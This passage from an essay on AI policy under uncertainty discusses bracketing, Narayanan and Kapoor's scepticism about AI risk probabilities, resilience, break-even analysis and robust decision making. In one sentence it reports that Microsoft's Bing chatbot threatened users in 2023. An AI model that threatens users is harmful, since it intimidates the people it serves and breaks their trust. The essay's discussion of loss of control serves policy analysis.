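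These examples show that people can easily be wrong about the direction of an effect, but Friederich doesn't estimate what share of attempts backfire. He also allows that an agent may tentatively expect one act to be better even when she finds the reasons hard to weigh. Someone who accepts precise best guesses could act on that expectation. His argument is strongest against donors who switch from bednets to AI safety because they want to feel less clueless.

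### Deciding by the effects one can assess

A donor who accepts all this might ignore the effects she can't assess and choose by the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this common-sense idea into a theory using imprecise probabilities. The paper offers two versions, which *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) explains in terms of the people an act might affect. In bottom-up bracketing, the agent considers each person separately, sets aside everyone for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, and adds up the effects on the others. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of people for which it is determinate which option is better.

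In the bednet case, the children who sleep under the nets are clearly better off. Someone born in the 25th century might gain or lose from the donation, so bottom-up bracketing leaves that person out. It does the same for a donation to Make-A-Wish. The comparison is then between saving a child's life and granting a child's wish, which favors bednets. This resembles Lenman's advice to consider only visible consequences, and neither approach excludes effects just because they are distant.

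An act's effects can be unclear for each person but clear for everyone together. Suppose that an act benefits one of two strangers by 10 and harms the other by 2, and you have no idea which will benefit. It also harms a third person by 1. Either stranger might gain or lose, so bottom-up bracketing sets both aside, counts only the harm of 1 and rejects the act. Top-down bracketing approves the act, because it is certain to do 7 more good than harm across all three people. The bottom-up method would also approve it if the two strangers lived in the same village and you considered villages instead of people. A defender of the bottom-up method therefore has to explain why people are the right units.

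Bracketing also raises a more basic problem for a consequentialist. She gives no weight to the effects she has set aside because she can't tell which act they favour, not because she believes they would be equally good whatever she did. They may be much larger than the effects she counts. When she uses bracketing to choose an act, she therefore can't conclude that the act has better consequences overall, or even a higher expected value. She still decides by consequences and still prefers helping more people to helping fewer, but she has given up the idea that all consequences matter, which was the reason for worrying about the distant future.

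Suppose again that a two-year slowdown could lower the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by as much as 1 percentage point, or raise it by as much as half a point. Most people alive today might be better or worse off, so bottom-up bracketing leaves them out. But a patient whose chance of survival falls by 5 points because a new treatment arrives two years late is worse off on every admissible probability. If only patients like her were left in the calculation, the government would have to reject the slowdown and give no weight to how it might affect the billions of others who could die.

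## The case against using AI risk probabilities in public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, on the evidence available, nobody can support these probabilities well enough for a government to rely on them. Suppose an official in a government considering a slowdown thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. She might reasonably change her own career because of that estimate, but on their view it would not justify restricting other people's research. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and they think companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful. They also accept that giving a probability to a unique event is not wrong in principle.

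### Three ways to support a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing how often similar events have happened, by reasoning from a model, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. The estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on the data, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor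 reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main things we want to know.

A good model can make up for a lack of observed frequencies, but AI forecasters have nothing comparable to the models used for asteroid risk. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Some AI forecasters assume that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain, but that is a guess, and it has no bearing on loss of control. A reader who commented on the essay added that scientists can calculate the asteroid risk on the assumption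 that nobody intervenes. That assumption is hard to apply to AI, because people create the risk, and companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

The remaining way to estimate the risk is by judgement. Experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more, so a government would need some way to decide whom to trust. It could look at forecasters' records, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at one kind of question carries over to a very different one. For example, a good record of predicting elections would not persuade us to believe someone's forecast that aliens will land within a year.

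Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary scoring can't, in practice, reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They forecast separate sets of events, whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would get the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

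This claim is too strong, because someone who suspected the problem could check the low forecasts separately. If a forecaster gave a 1 percent probability to each of 300 unrelated events that each had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would happen. If her forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5 percent. But this check would cover ordinary rare events, and it would still be unclear whether her skill carried over to AI.

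Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In a long forecasting tournament on existential risks, few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster has reason to report the high end of her range. This last point is less persuasive because, as they acknowledge in a note, the rules reward her for reporting the mean of her range, which is the number an expected-value calculation requires. If she thinks 0.01 percent and 1 percent are equally likely to be right, the mean is about 0.5 percent,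 or 50 times the lower figure.

### Justifying a restriction to people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters could also underestimate the risk. They set this aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom, and those people cite high estimates.

One argument against using AI risk probabilities in policy starts from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar idea, that citizens settling fundamental political questions should appeal to common sense and uncontroversial scientific conclusions. Suppose a government forbids companies to publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. Researchers and small firms that would have used those models lose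 access to them, and they can ask why. Under this principle, an official who answers that a respected forecaster put the risk at 10 percent must also be able to explain how the forecaster arrived at that number.

The principle is much less demanding when a government only spends money. It could fund defences against AI attacks, or prepare for job losses, on evidence that wouldn't justify a licensing system. Narayanan and Kapoor think many people already see the difference. Some opponents of California's AI safety bill were companies protecting their own interests, but others felt the state was exceeding its authority because its reasons convinced only people who already shared the bill's assumptions.

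A consequentialist can't accept this asymmetry as it stands, because she counts a death the same whether it follows from a restriction or from the lack of one. She might still adopt the principle as a rule, in the way Hooker recommends, if governments that restrict people based on unexplained numbers usually do more harm than good. She can check whether they do against history.

It is also unclear how controversial a belief must be before the state has to ignore it. Reasonable people disagree about the economic forecasts behind interest rates and the epidemic models behind school closures. People exposed to a danger can also make the same complaint as people who are restricted. If a company publishes a model that might help someone build a pathogen, it imposes a risk on strangers because it believes the model is safe, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. The principle favours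 the company only if we also assume that a state must justify its own interference but not the risks it lets others impose.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The argument Kruus borrowed from Karl Popper is older and would rule out much more than AI probabilities. Popper argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he directed this argument against people who thought they had found laws of history, especially Marxists. *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that he had worked out his main criticisms by 1935, and that in the preface to the 1957 edition he claimed to have since found a strict refutation.

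Someone in 1900 who predicted the transistor well enough to explain how it worked would have invented it. Popper argued that no predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance.

This shows that we can't know the content of a future discovery, not that we can't estimate how likely one is. A drug company doesn't know which of its new compounds will work, but it knows that roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved, and it can plan its spending around that. The argument also doesn't apply to things that new knowledge is unlikely to change. Demographers can predict fairly well how many 40-year-olds there will be in 20 years, because those people are already 20. Popper agreed that his argument refuted only predictions of social developments that the growth of knowledge could influence. As a column from the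 libertarian Mises Institute explains, he thought that science should make testable predictions of the form "if you want A, do B", and he rejected historical prophecies of the form "A will happen".

Forecasts of transformative AI are especially vulnerable to the argument because they predict the growth of knowledge itself. If transformative AI requires a method nobody has thought of, a forecaster can only estimate how often research fields make discoveries of that size, which requires a reference class. The argument is weaker if present methods are nearly enough. Seth Lazar, who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on anticipatory ethics, thinks there is a real chance of transformative AI within a decade. If it comes that soon, he expects it to resemble today's systems at least as much as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, resembles GPT-2, from 2019. It is harder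 to predict what such an AI would discover. Lazar compares predicting a world of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what would happen if someone asked a genie for infinite wishes.

Unpredictable discoveries wouldn't affect the government's comparison if they were equally likely under both policies, but a two-year slowdown would change who does research and when, and so which discoveries come first. Popper's argument is therefore a serious obstacle to forecasting the slowdown's effects over a century. It doesn't help someone who wants to continue without a slowdown either, since she can't predict that nobody will discover something dangerous.

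### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will spread through society much as earlier technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They again refuse to base policy on probabilities and add that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. Instead, they want governments to prefer measures that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

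"AI as Normal Technology" proposes resilience as a general strategy, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It contrasts this with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can get powerful AI through licences, export controls on chips or bans on publishing weights. One of its examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish fraud from marketing, so a developer can't prevent phishing without also blocking legitimate uses. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training work whether or not a machine wrote the email. Similarly, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

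Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation is hard to enforce, because many organisations know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. Nonproliferation could also make society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, thousands of applications will depend on the same models and share their flaws. Shared flaws helped computer worms spread in the 2000s through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows.

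In May 2026 they returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of AI and jobs but argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary regulation. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who would not be directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't think such interventions are always wrong, but they think each of these features calls for a stronger justification. They rank voluntary testing of new models before release fairly low on this scale and a mandatory two-year slowdown much higher, especially if a president imposed it by executive order.

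The second feature fits misuse better than other dangers. A terrorist who uses a company's model is responsible for the attack, but the company is responsible if it loses control of its own system.

Their historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, and proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also discuss nuclear weapons, where nonproliferation has been enormously expensive but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Since models with public weights are only months behind the best private ones, they argue that restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months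 at most, and that the urgent task is to prepare for everyone having it.

### Whether the advice depends on a forecast

In slides on the same work, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and that policymakers should improve resilience and promote diffusion, the spread of a technology through society. The claim about timing is a long-run forecast. He and Kapoor call it their median outcome and assign no probabilities to it.

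*AI as Normal Technology* offers evidence for its projection that AI's effects will take decades. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Still, the projection depends on the judgement that AI belongs in the same reference class as electricity, computers and the internet. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. It adds that the original paper's policy conclusions may still be correct, because a technology as abnormal as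 AI makes it more urgent to keep defences ahead of attacks.

The reply to Thompson shows that slow diffusion supports their claim that AI won't suddenly replace large numbers of workers, but not their claim about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. The misuse claim depends on whether AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. As evidence, they cite automated tools that for years have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could use these tools for free, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. But expecting AI to follow the same pattern is also a forecast, and they admit that AI might give attackers the advantage for a while, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

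How much the forecasts matter depends on the measure. *AI as Normal Technology* divides resilience measures into four groups and predicts that three of them will help however AI develops. These three include protecting a free press, funding research on risks, requiring developers to be transparent and building early warning systems. A government has reason to adopt such measures without knowing whether AI will be a normal technology. The fourth group, which includes encouraging companies to publish their models' weights, would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

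For that group they can't avoid the question of probability. Let *q* be the probability that AI becomes hard to control. Suppose that encouraging open release brings a benefit *B* if it doesn't and does harm *D* if it does. The policy then has positive expected value only if

$$q < \frac{B}{B + D}$$

If the harm from open release would be 1,000 times the benefit, the probability of that harm, *q*, must be below about 0.1 percent for the expected benefit to outweigh the expected harm. Someone who thinks we can't put any number on *q* has no grounds for saying it is that low. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open release cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Although they could fairly reply that a government doesn't need a calculation to leave open release legal, it does need some reason to promote it.

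Another reader made a similar point about the 2024 essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If the risk is too uncertain to estimate, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would increase it. They give reasons, such as the fragility of relying on a few companies, but people who favour restrictions have reasons too, and neither side can cite a frequency or a tested model.

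### Acting before the evidence is in

In defence and intelligence, governments already act on probabilities based on judgement. American intelligence analysts give words such as "likely" agreed numerical meanings; "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, analysts and advisers put the probability that he was there anywhere from below 50 percent to about 95 percent. President Obama ordered the raid anyway, without an observed frequency or a tested model to support these estimates.

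Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters have skill in geopolitics. They also cite Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can deserve different treatment, depending partly on the quality of the evidence and on how far reasonable opinions differ. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, analysts had photographs of the site and years of intelligence about a courier, and once the raid began they learned within hours whether he was there. AI forecasters have much less to go on. The raid also didn't restrict what American citizens could do, as AI policy might.

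Nuclear war is a closer comparison. No two nuclear powers have fought an all-out nuclear war, yet governments spend heavily on preventing one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we know this risk is real, whereas the true risk of a catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals may be zero. They call such risks speculative and compare the AI risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further observations then ruled out an impact. The example supports their advice to gather evidence before taking drastic action, but it also shows that a risk can be speculative and still deserve serious attention. Astronomers could safely wait because they had seven years and knew which observations would settle the question.

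A government's decision to wait also has long-run effects. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, notes that delay carries its own risks, even though uncertainty makes it tempting. To justify continuing by its consequences, a government would have to show that *dL* is smaller than *C* in the earlier formula, and the fact that nobody knows *p* doesn't show this. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy may still be a reason not to impose the slowdown, because the government would lack the right to stop people, but it doesn't show that continuing is better.

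*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise firms not to write down hazards they notice, because the documents could be used against them in court. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A long run of success can hide a danger, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986.

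They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is only partly fair, because the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

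Casper and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend on the comparison. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which impose little burden and produce the missing information. They list 15 goals, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

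Casper and colleagues name Narayanan and Kapoor among those who want policymakers to hold back, but the two sides disagree little about process rules. *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends transparency requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and describes some of its proposals as "evidence-seeking policies". The remaining disagreement is about substantive rules such as the two-year slowdown. A government could first require developers to register large training runs and report incidents, which it can defend without an estimate of *p*, and decide about the slowdown when it knows more. But this works only if warning signs appear early enough to act on. If the first clear evidence of danger would be the catastrophe itself, a government that waits for evidence is in effect deciding never to slow down.

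## The case for decisions that hold up across many forecasts

A government doesn't need a precise probability of disaster to have a good reason to prepare for one. Suppose that preparing costs 1, that a disaster would cause a loss of 50, and that preparation would cut this loss by a fifth. Preparing then saves 10 if the disaster happens and nothing if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, the expected gain from preparing is

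$$(0.2 \times 50)p - 1 = 10p - 1$$

The expected gain from preparing is positive whenever *p* is above 10 percent. A forecaster who says 15 percent expects a gain of 0.5, and one who says 60 percent expects a gain of 5. Both recommend preparing, so the government can act before they settle their disagreement.

This method is called break-even analysis. The analyst works out how likely the disaster would have to be for the measure to be worth taking, and then looks for evidence that it is at least that likely. An official who argues this way needs to meet only the least demanding reading of the predictability condition, which is to know which act is better. The method is also a partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that experts' estimates of AI risk are too far apart to use, because the disagreement matters only if the break-even probability falls within the range of estimates.

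Often the disagreement does matter. If the lower forecaster says 4 percent instead of 15, she expects preparing to lose 0.6, and the forecasts no longer settle the choice. That figure already accounts for the government risking only 1 to save 10, so someone who still wants to prepare must be giving the higher forecast some weight. Weighting 4 and 60 percent equally gives 32 percent, well above the break-even point of 10 percent. Looking for a cheaper measure may be more useful than arguing about the weights. If the government could buy the same protection for 0.3, the break-even point would fall to 3 percent and both forecasters would again favor preparing.

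Both the probability of disaster and the effectiveness of preparation are uncertain. If preparation cuts the loss by a fraction *e*, the break-even probability is 1/(50*e*). This is 5 percent for a measure that cuts the loss by 40 percent, but 100 percent for one that cuts it by 2 percent, so the weaker measure could never produce a net gain. An official can justify preparing with only a rough estimate of the probability of disaster, but she needs fairly good evidence of how much the preparation would reduce the loss.

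### Robust decision making

Most policy choices involve several options and many uncertain numbers at once. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed around 2000, extends the same idea to these choices. They designed it for "deep uncertainty", where analysts can list plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood, or don't even know what to list. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions, not better predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* calls the procedure running the analysis backward, because it starts from a proposed decision instead of a forecast. It goes roughly as follows:

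1. The decision-makers list their goals, the policies open to them and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to run each policy through a large number of plausible futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. They revise the policies, or add new ones, to deal with those failures, and run the model again.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes how Robalino and Lempert applied it to climate policy in 2000. They asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. They modelled a varied population of energy users whose choices affect the economy and, through it, one another's later choices. Where the evidence gave only a range for a quantity, they kept the range. They then used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of values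 to represent the much larger set of possible futures, and compared a tax, a subsidy and a mixture of the two in each.

The mixture could beat the tax alone if users had different preferences and either clean technologies offered significant increasing returns to scale or users learned about them by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert also worked out which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about learning and scale. The mixture was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. This is break-even analysis with two probabilities instead of one. A minister can use the result without accepting anyone's forecast, because it shows which forecasts she would have to reject to prefer the tax.

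### Three policies and three arrival dates

A toy example illustrates the comparison for AI. Suppose a government can slow frontier development for two years now, prepare to impose limits later, or carry on as before. Preparing means hiring experts, testing new models and drafting rules. Transformative AI may arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2060. The table gives an invented total loss for each policy and arrival date, counting both the harm from AI and the cost of the policy. The number in brackets is the policy's regret, which is its loss minus the lowest loss among the three policies for that date.

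| Policy | AI arrives in 2030 | AI arrives in 2040 | AI arrives in 2060 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | 25 (0) | 35 (20) | 20 (15) | 20 |
| Prepare | 35 (10) | 15 (0) | 10 (5) | 10 |
| Carry on | 90 (65) | 30 (15) | 5 (0) | 65 |

Each policy is best for one date. Slowing down helps most if AI arrives in 2030, but if it arrives in 2040, the government will have used up its slowdown too early. Carrying on is best if there are decades left to learn, but disastrous if AI arrives sooner. Preparing is never more than 10 worse than the best policy, so a government that wants to limit its largest regret would choose it.

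Someone who prefers expected value can check how much this choice depends on the forecast. Preparing has a lower expected loss than slowing down whenever the probability of arrival in 2030 is below 50 percent, and a lower one than carrying on whenever the probability of arrival in 2060 is below 75 percent, however the remaining probability is divided. So a forecaster who gives 2030, 2040 and 2060 probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent would prepare, and so would one who gives them 45, 35 and 20. But for a third forecaster, who gives them 70, 10 and 20, slowing down has an expected loss of 25 and preparing one of 28. Making the robust choice would raise her expected loss by 3, and she may reasonably ask why she should accept that because other people have doubts.

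The next step is to revise the policy of preparing, which does worst in 2030, perhaps because the legislature would need a year to pass limits after the first warning. Suppose passing an emergency law in advance would add 1 to the policy's cost and reduce the harm in 2030 by 8. The losses would then be 28, 16 and 11, and the largest regret would fall from 10 to 6. An analyst who looked only for the best of the original three policies would miss this improvement.

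The numbers are invented, which is a serious limitation when applying the method to AI rather than climate. Robalino and Lempert could use economic research to narrow the ranges in their model. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, AI forecasters have no comparable model. Running a thousand futures through a poor model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they are right. The futures also include only the uncertainties that someone thought of. Lempert and colleagues admit that no one can list in advance every factor that may matter, and they encourage participants to add new futures and strategies. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the further argument that a policy which does acceptably in all the futures we can imagine is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in those we can't, though they aren't sure they would endorse it.

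### Whether good enough is good enough

Robust satisficing is the rule of choosing the option that does acceptably well over the widest range of possibilities. "Satisficing" means aiming for a satisfactory result instead of the best one. The rule is appealing in Jackson's example of the doctor, where drug A gives the patient acceptable relief whatever the facts are, while each of the other drugs may kill him.

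Mogensen and Thorstad think the rule has to be defended mainly on principle, because there is almost no evidence that it leads to good results. Studies of the method examine how decision-makers use and perceive it today, not how their decisions turn out in the long run. If we knew which ways of deciding work over centuries, we wouldn't be so uncertain in the first place.

The philosopher John Broome recommends making our best guesses about climate probabilities and maximising expected value. The usual objection is that the best policy on our best guess may be terrible on other probabilities that the evidence also allows. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that this objection also applies to several rules for imprecise credences. Under the maximality rule, one admissible probability function can make an act permissible even if the act does worse than an alternative on all the others. A rule that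 compares only the lowest expected values depends only on the most pessimistic function. Robust satisficing also takes the moderate functions into account, because it favours the policy whose expected value is acceptable on the largest share of the admissible functions.

Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to explain why a policy should be acceptable on most of the probability functions rather than the best on most of them. Each probability function is a voter. Suppose 60 percent of the voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If each votes for a favourite, the mixture wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the mixture, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax wins with 40 percent against 30 and 30, though no one has changed their mind about it. If voters could instead approve of every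 option they found acceptable, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other, and dividing the mixture would not make the tax win. We can divide a policy into versions indefinitely, so a good rule for choosing policies shouldn't depend on how we divide them.

This protection, however, requires a standard for acceptable results that doesn't depend on which options are available. Robust decision making usually measures acceptability by regret, which does depend on them. Suppose someone adds a fourth policy to the AI table, with a loss of 10 in 2030 and 80 otherwise. Preparing now then has a regret of 25 in 2030 instead of 10, although its losses are the same as before. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard, which they think also fits the idea of a catastrophe better. If global warming made the Earth uninhabitable, it would be a catastrophe even if nobody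 could have prevented it and the regret was therefore zero.

Someone has to choose the fixed standard, and it determines which policies pass. If the government accepts any loss up to 40, slowing down and preparing both pass for all three dates. If the limit is 30, neither policy passes for every date. When more than one option passes, Mogensen and Thorstad allow a decision-maker to choose between them on other grounds, for instance by rejecting one that is worse whatever happens. Their defence is also tentative, since other voting methods might do better than approval voting without needing a standard of acceptability.

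### How probabilities come back in

To say that a policy is acceptable on the largest share of probability functions, you need a way to measure shares, and such a measure looks like a probability assigned to probabilities. The decision theorist L. J. Savage argued that anyone who has these second-order probabilities also has ordinary ones. If you think the right probability of disaster is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, your own probability is 20 percent. Supporters of robust decision making would then have the single number they had said the evidence couldn't supply.

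Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a second-order probability makes sense only if exactly one of the functions is correct. Many philosophers who accept imprecise credences think that none of the functions is correct, because the right response to vague evidence is a vague opinion. If so, a measure of how many functions favour a policy is not the probability that one of those functions is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, and they note that specialists in deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist.

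The objection is harder to escape when analysts count futures instead of probability functions, as they usually do. One of the futures will be the real one, so a measure over them behaves just like a probability. Three operations researchers who helped introduce robustness as a criterion in 1972 themselves noted that their rule gives the same answer as treating every future as equally likely and counting only whether the result is acceptable.

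The AI table shows why this matters. Suppose the government counts the dates for which each policy's regret is at most 5. Preparing passes for two of the three dates, and each of the other policies passes for one. But if an analyst lists 2029, 2030 and 2031 separately, with the same losses in each, slowing down passes for three dates out of five and preparing for only two, even though the evidence is the same. The same problem arose with the square, where indifference about side length and indifference about area gave different probabilities.

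A government can avoid counting the dates on which a policy does well by requiring it to do acceptably on every date, or by looking only at its largest regret. Both methods still depend on which futures the analyst lists. If she added one in which AI arrives next month and no policy works, every policy would fail the first test. She leaves it out because she thinks it too unlikely to plan for, which is a rough judgement of probability.

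The objection shows that robust decision making needs probabilities, but it is much weaker against the claim that rough ones are enough. An analyst who leaves out scenarios where transformative AI arrives next month needs only to be confident that this is very unlikely, which is much easier to support than a specific probability for 2030.

If preparing has the lower expected loss under every probability the evidence allows, a consequentialist has an ordinary reason to prefer it and needs no new rule. The best cases for robust policies are of this kind. Showing that preparing is acceptable under most of those probabilities doesn't prove that it is better, so she would then have to defend robust satisficing as a principle.

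### Sorting policies by how much depends on the date

Sarma and colleagues apply this approach to AI. They begin with the common argument that governments should plan for an early arrival because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. If advanced AI came in the early 2030s, a government that had done nothing would face dangerous systems without safeguards. If it came in 2050, a government that had prepared in the 2020s would have paid early for testing, monitoring and technical staff, which would have been useful anyway.

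They think this argument can go too far, because people can use a remote chance of catastrophe to defend almost any amount of precaution. Badly designed rules may also favour large companies over small ones, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that never happened. In the opening example's terms, preparation may cost much more than 1, and the largest part of that cost may be the hardest to see.

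Sarma and colleagues therefore separate policies that are worth having whenever AI arrives from those that make sense only on some timelines. The first group includes technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. (Most of the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would also belong here.) Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI arrives early, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. Sarma and colleagues want governments to be open about these assumptions and revisit them as evidence comes in.

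Tying security measures to what AI systems can do requires giving officials access to models before release, and governments should plan for this using the earlier of the plausible dates. Economic policy can't wait entirely for visible effects on jobs, because a government must act before the evidence arrives whenever its response takes longer than the warning. Passing laws and building the offices to run better unemployment insurance and retraining may take years, so help that starts only when people lose their jobs would come too late.

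Under the framework, support for research, computing infrastructure and training should continue whatever anyone believes about when advanced AI will arrive, because stopping and starting is expensive. This is the least convincing part of the framework, since a policy is robust only to the uncertainties, and for the values, it has been tested against. The policy may do well for every arrival date and still do badly if advanced AI turns out to be hard to control, because it could bring a dangerous system closer. Sarma and colleagues also aim partly to keep the United States ahead in AI, and someone who doubts that aim will not find the policy robust.

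Governments should name observable signs in advance so that they know when to reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would count against long timelines: AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying a fixed response to such signs. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests whose designers had expected them to stay hard for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define beforehand, people disagree about what they mean once a system reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

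A government that keeps full discretion can adjust to what it learns but can also keep putting off action, while one that binds itself may have to follow a rule that no longer makes sense. Sarma and colleagues lean towards discretion. They also concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. So even their robust policies depend to some extent on when transformative AI arrives.

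### The technological horizon

A list of plausible futures is useful only if planners understand those futures well enough to judge how policies would perform in them. Seth Lazar, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls the limit of this understanding the technological horizon. The understanding requires knowledge of both present AI and the society that will use it. Almost anything could be true of a purely hypothetical system, and we have no way to influence its design. And if we imagine a society unlike ours, we have to invent a whole world before we can say what AI would do to it.

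Lazar thinks that within the horizon we can learn a good deal without predicting which future will happen. His main example is AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out long tasks without direct supervision. They might stay too unreliable for most work, become as good as a competent person with a computer, or go far beyond that. We can study what would probably go wrong in each case. For instance, if large technology platforms control the agents people rely on, the platforms will tend to gain power. That is a reason to encourage other designs now, whichever case comes about.

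Lazar cites an earlier success, in which researchers showed that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would discriminate against minorities, and proposed remedies. He believes their warnings are part of the reason the harm has been smaller than readers of that research might have feared. This is plausible but hard to verify, since the harm might have been smaller for other reasons.

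Lazar suspects that transformative AI lies inside the horizon, although his definition seems to place it outside. He defines it as AI that rapidly and radically changes nearly every sector of society and has unprecedented abilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. But it could arrive within a decade, and it would then probably resemble present systems. Today's frontier companies would probably build it, so people can influence its developers now, and society would still be broadly the one we know.

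He says that the matter turns on two questions:

- Will transformative AI come from systems that resemble present ones in the ways that matter?
- Will the rest of the world still be much as it is now when developers build it?

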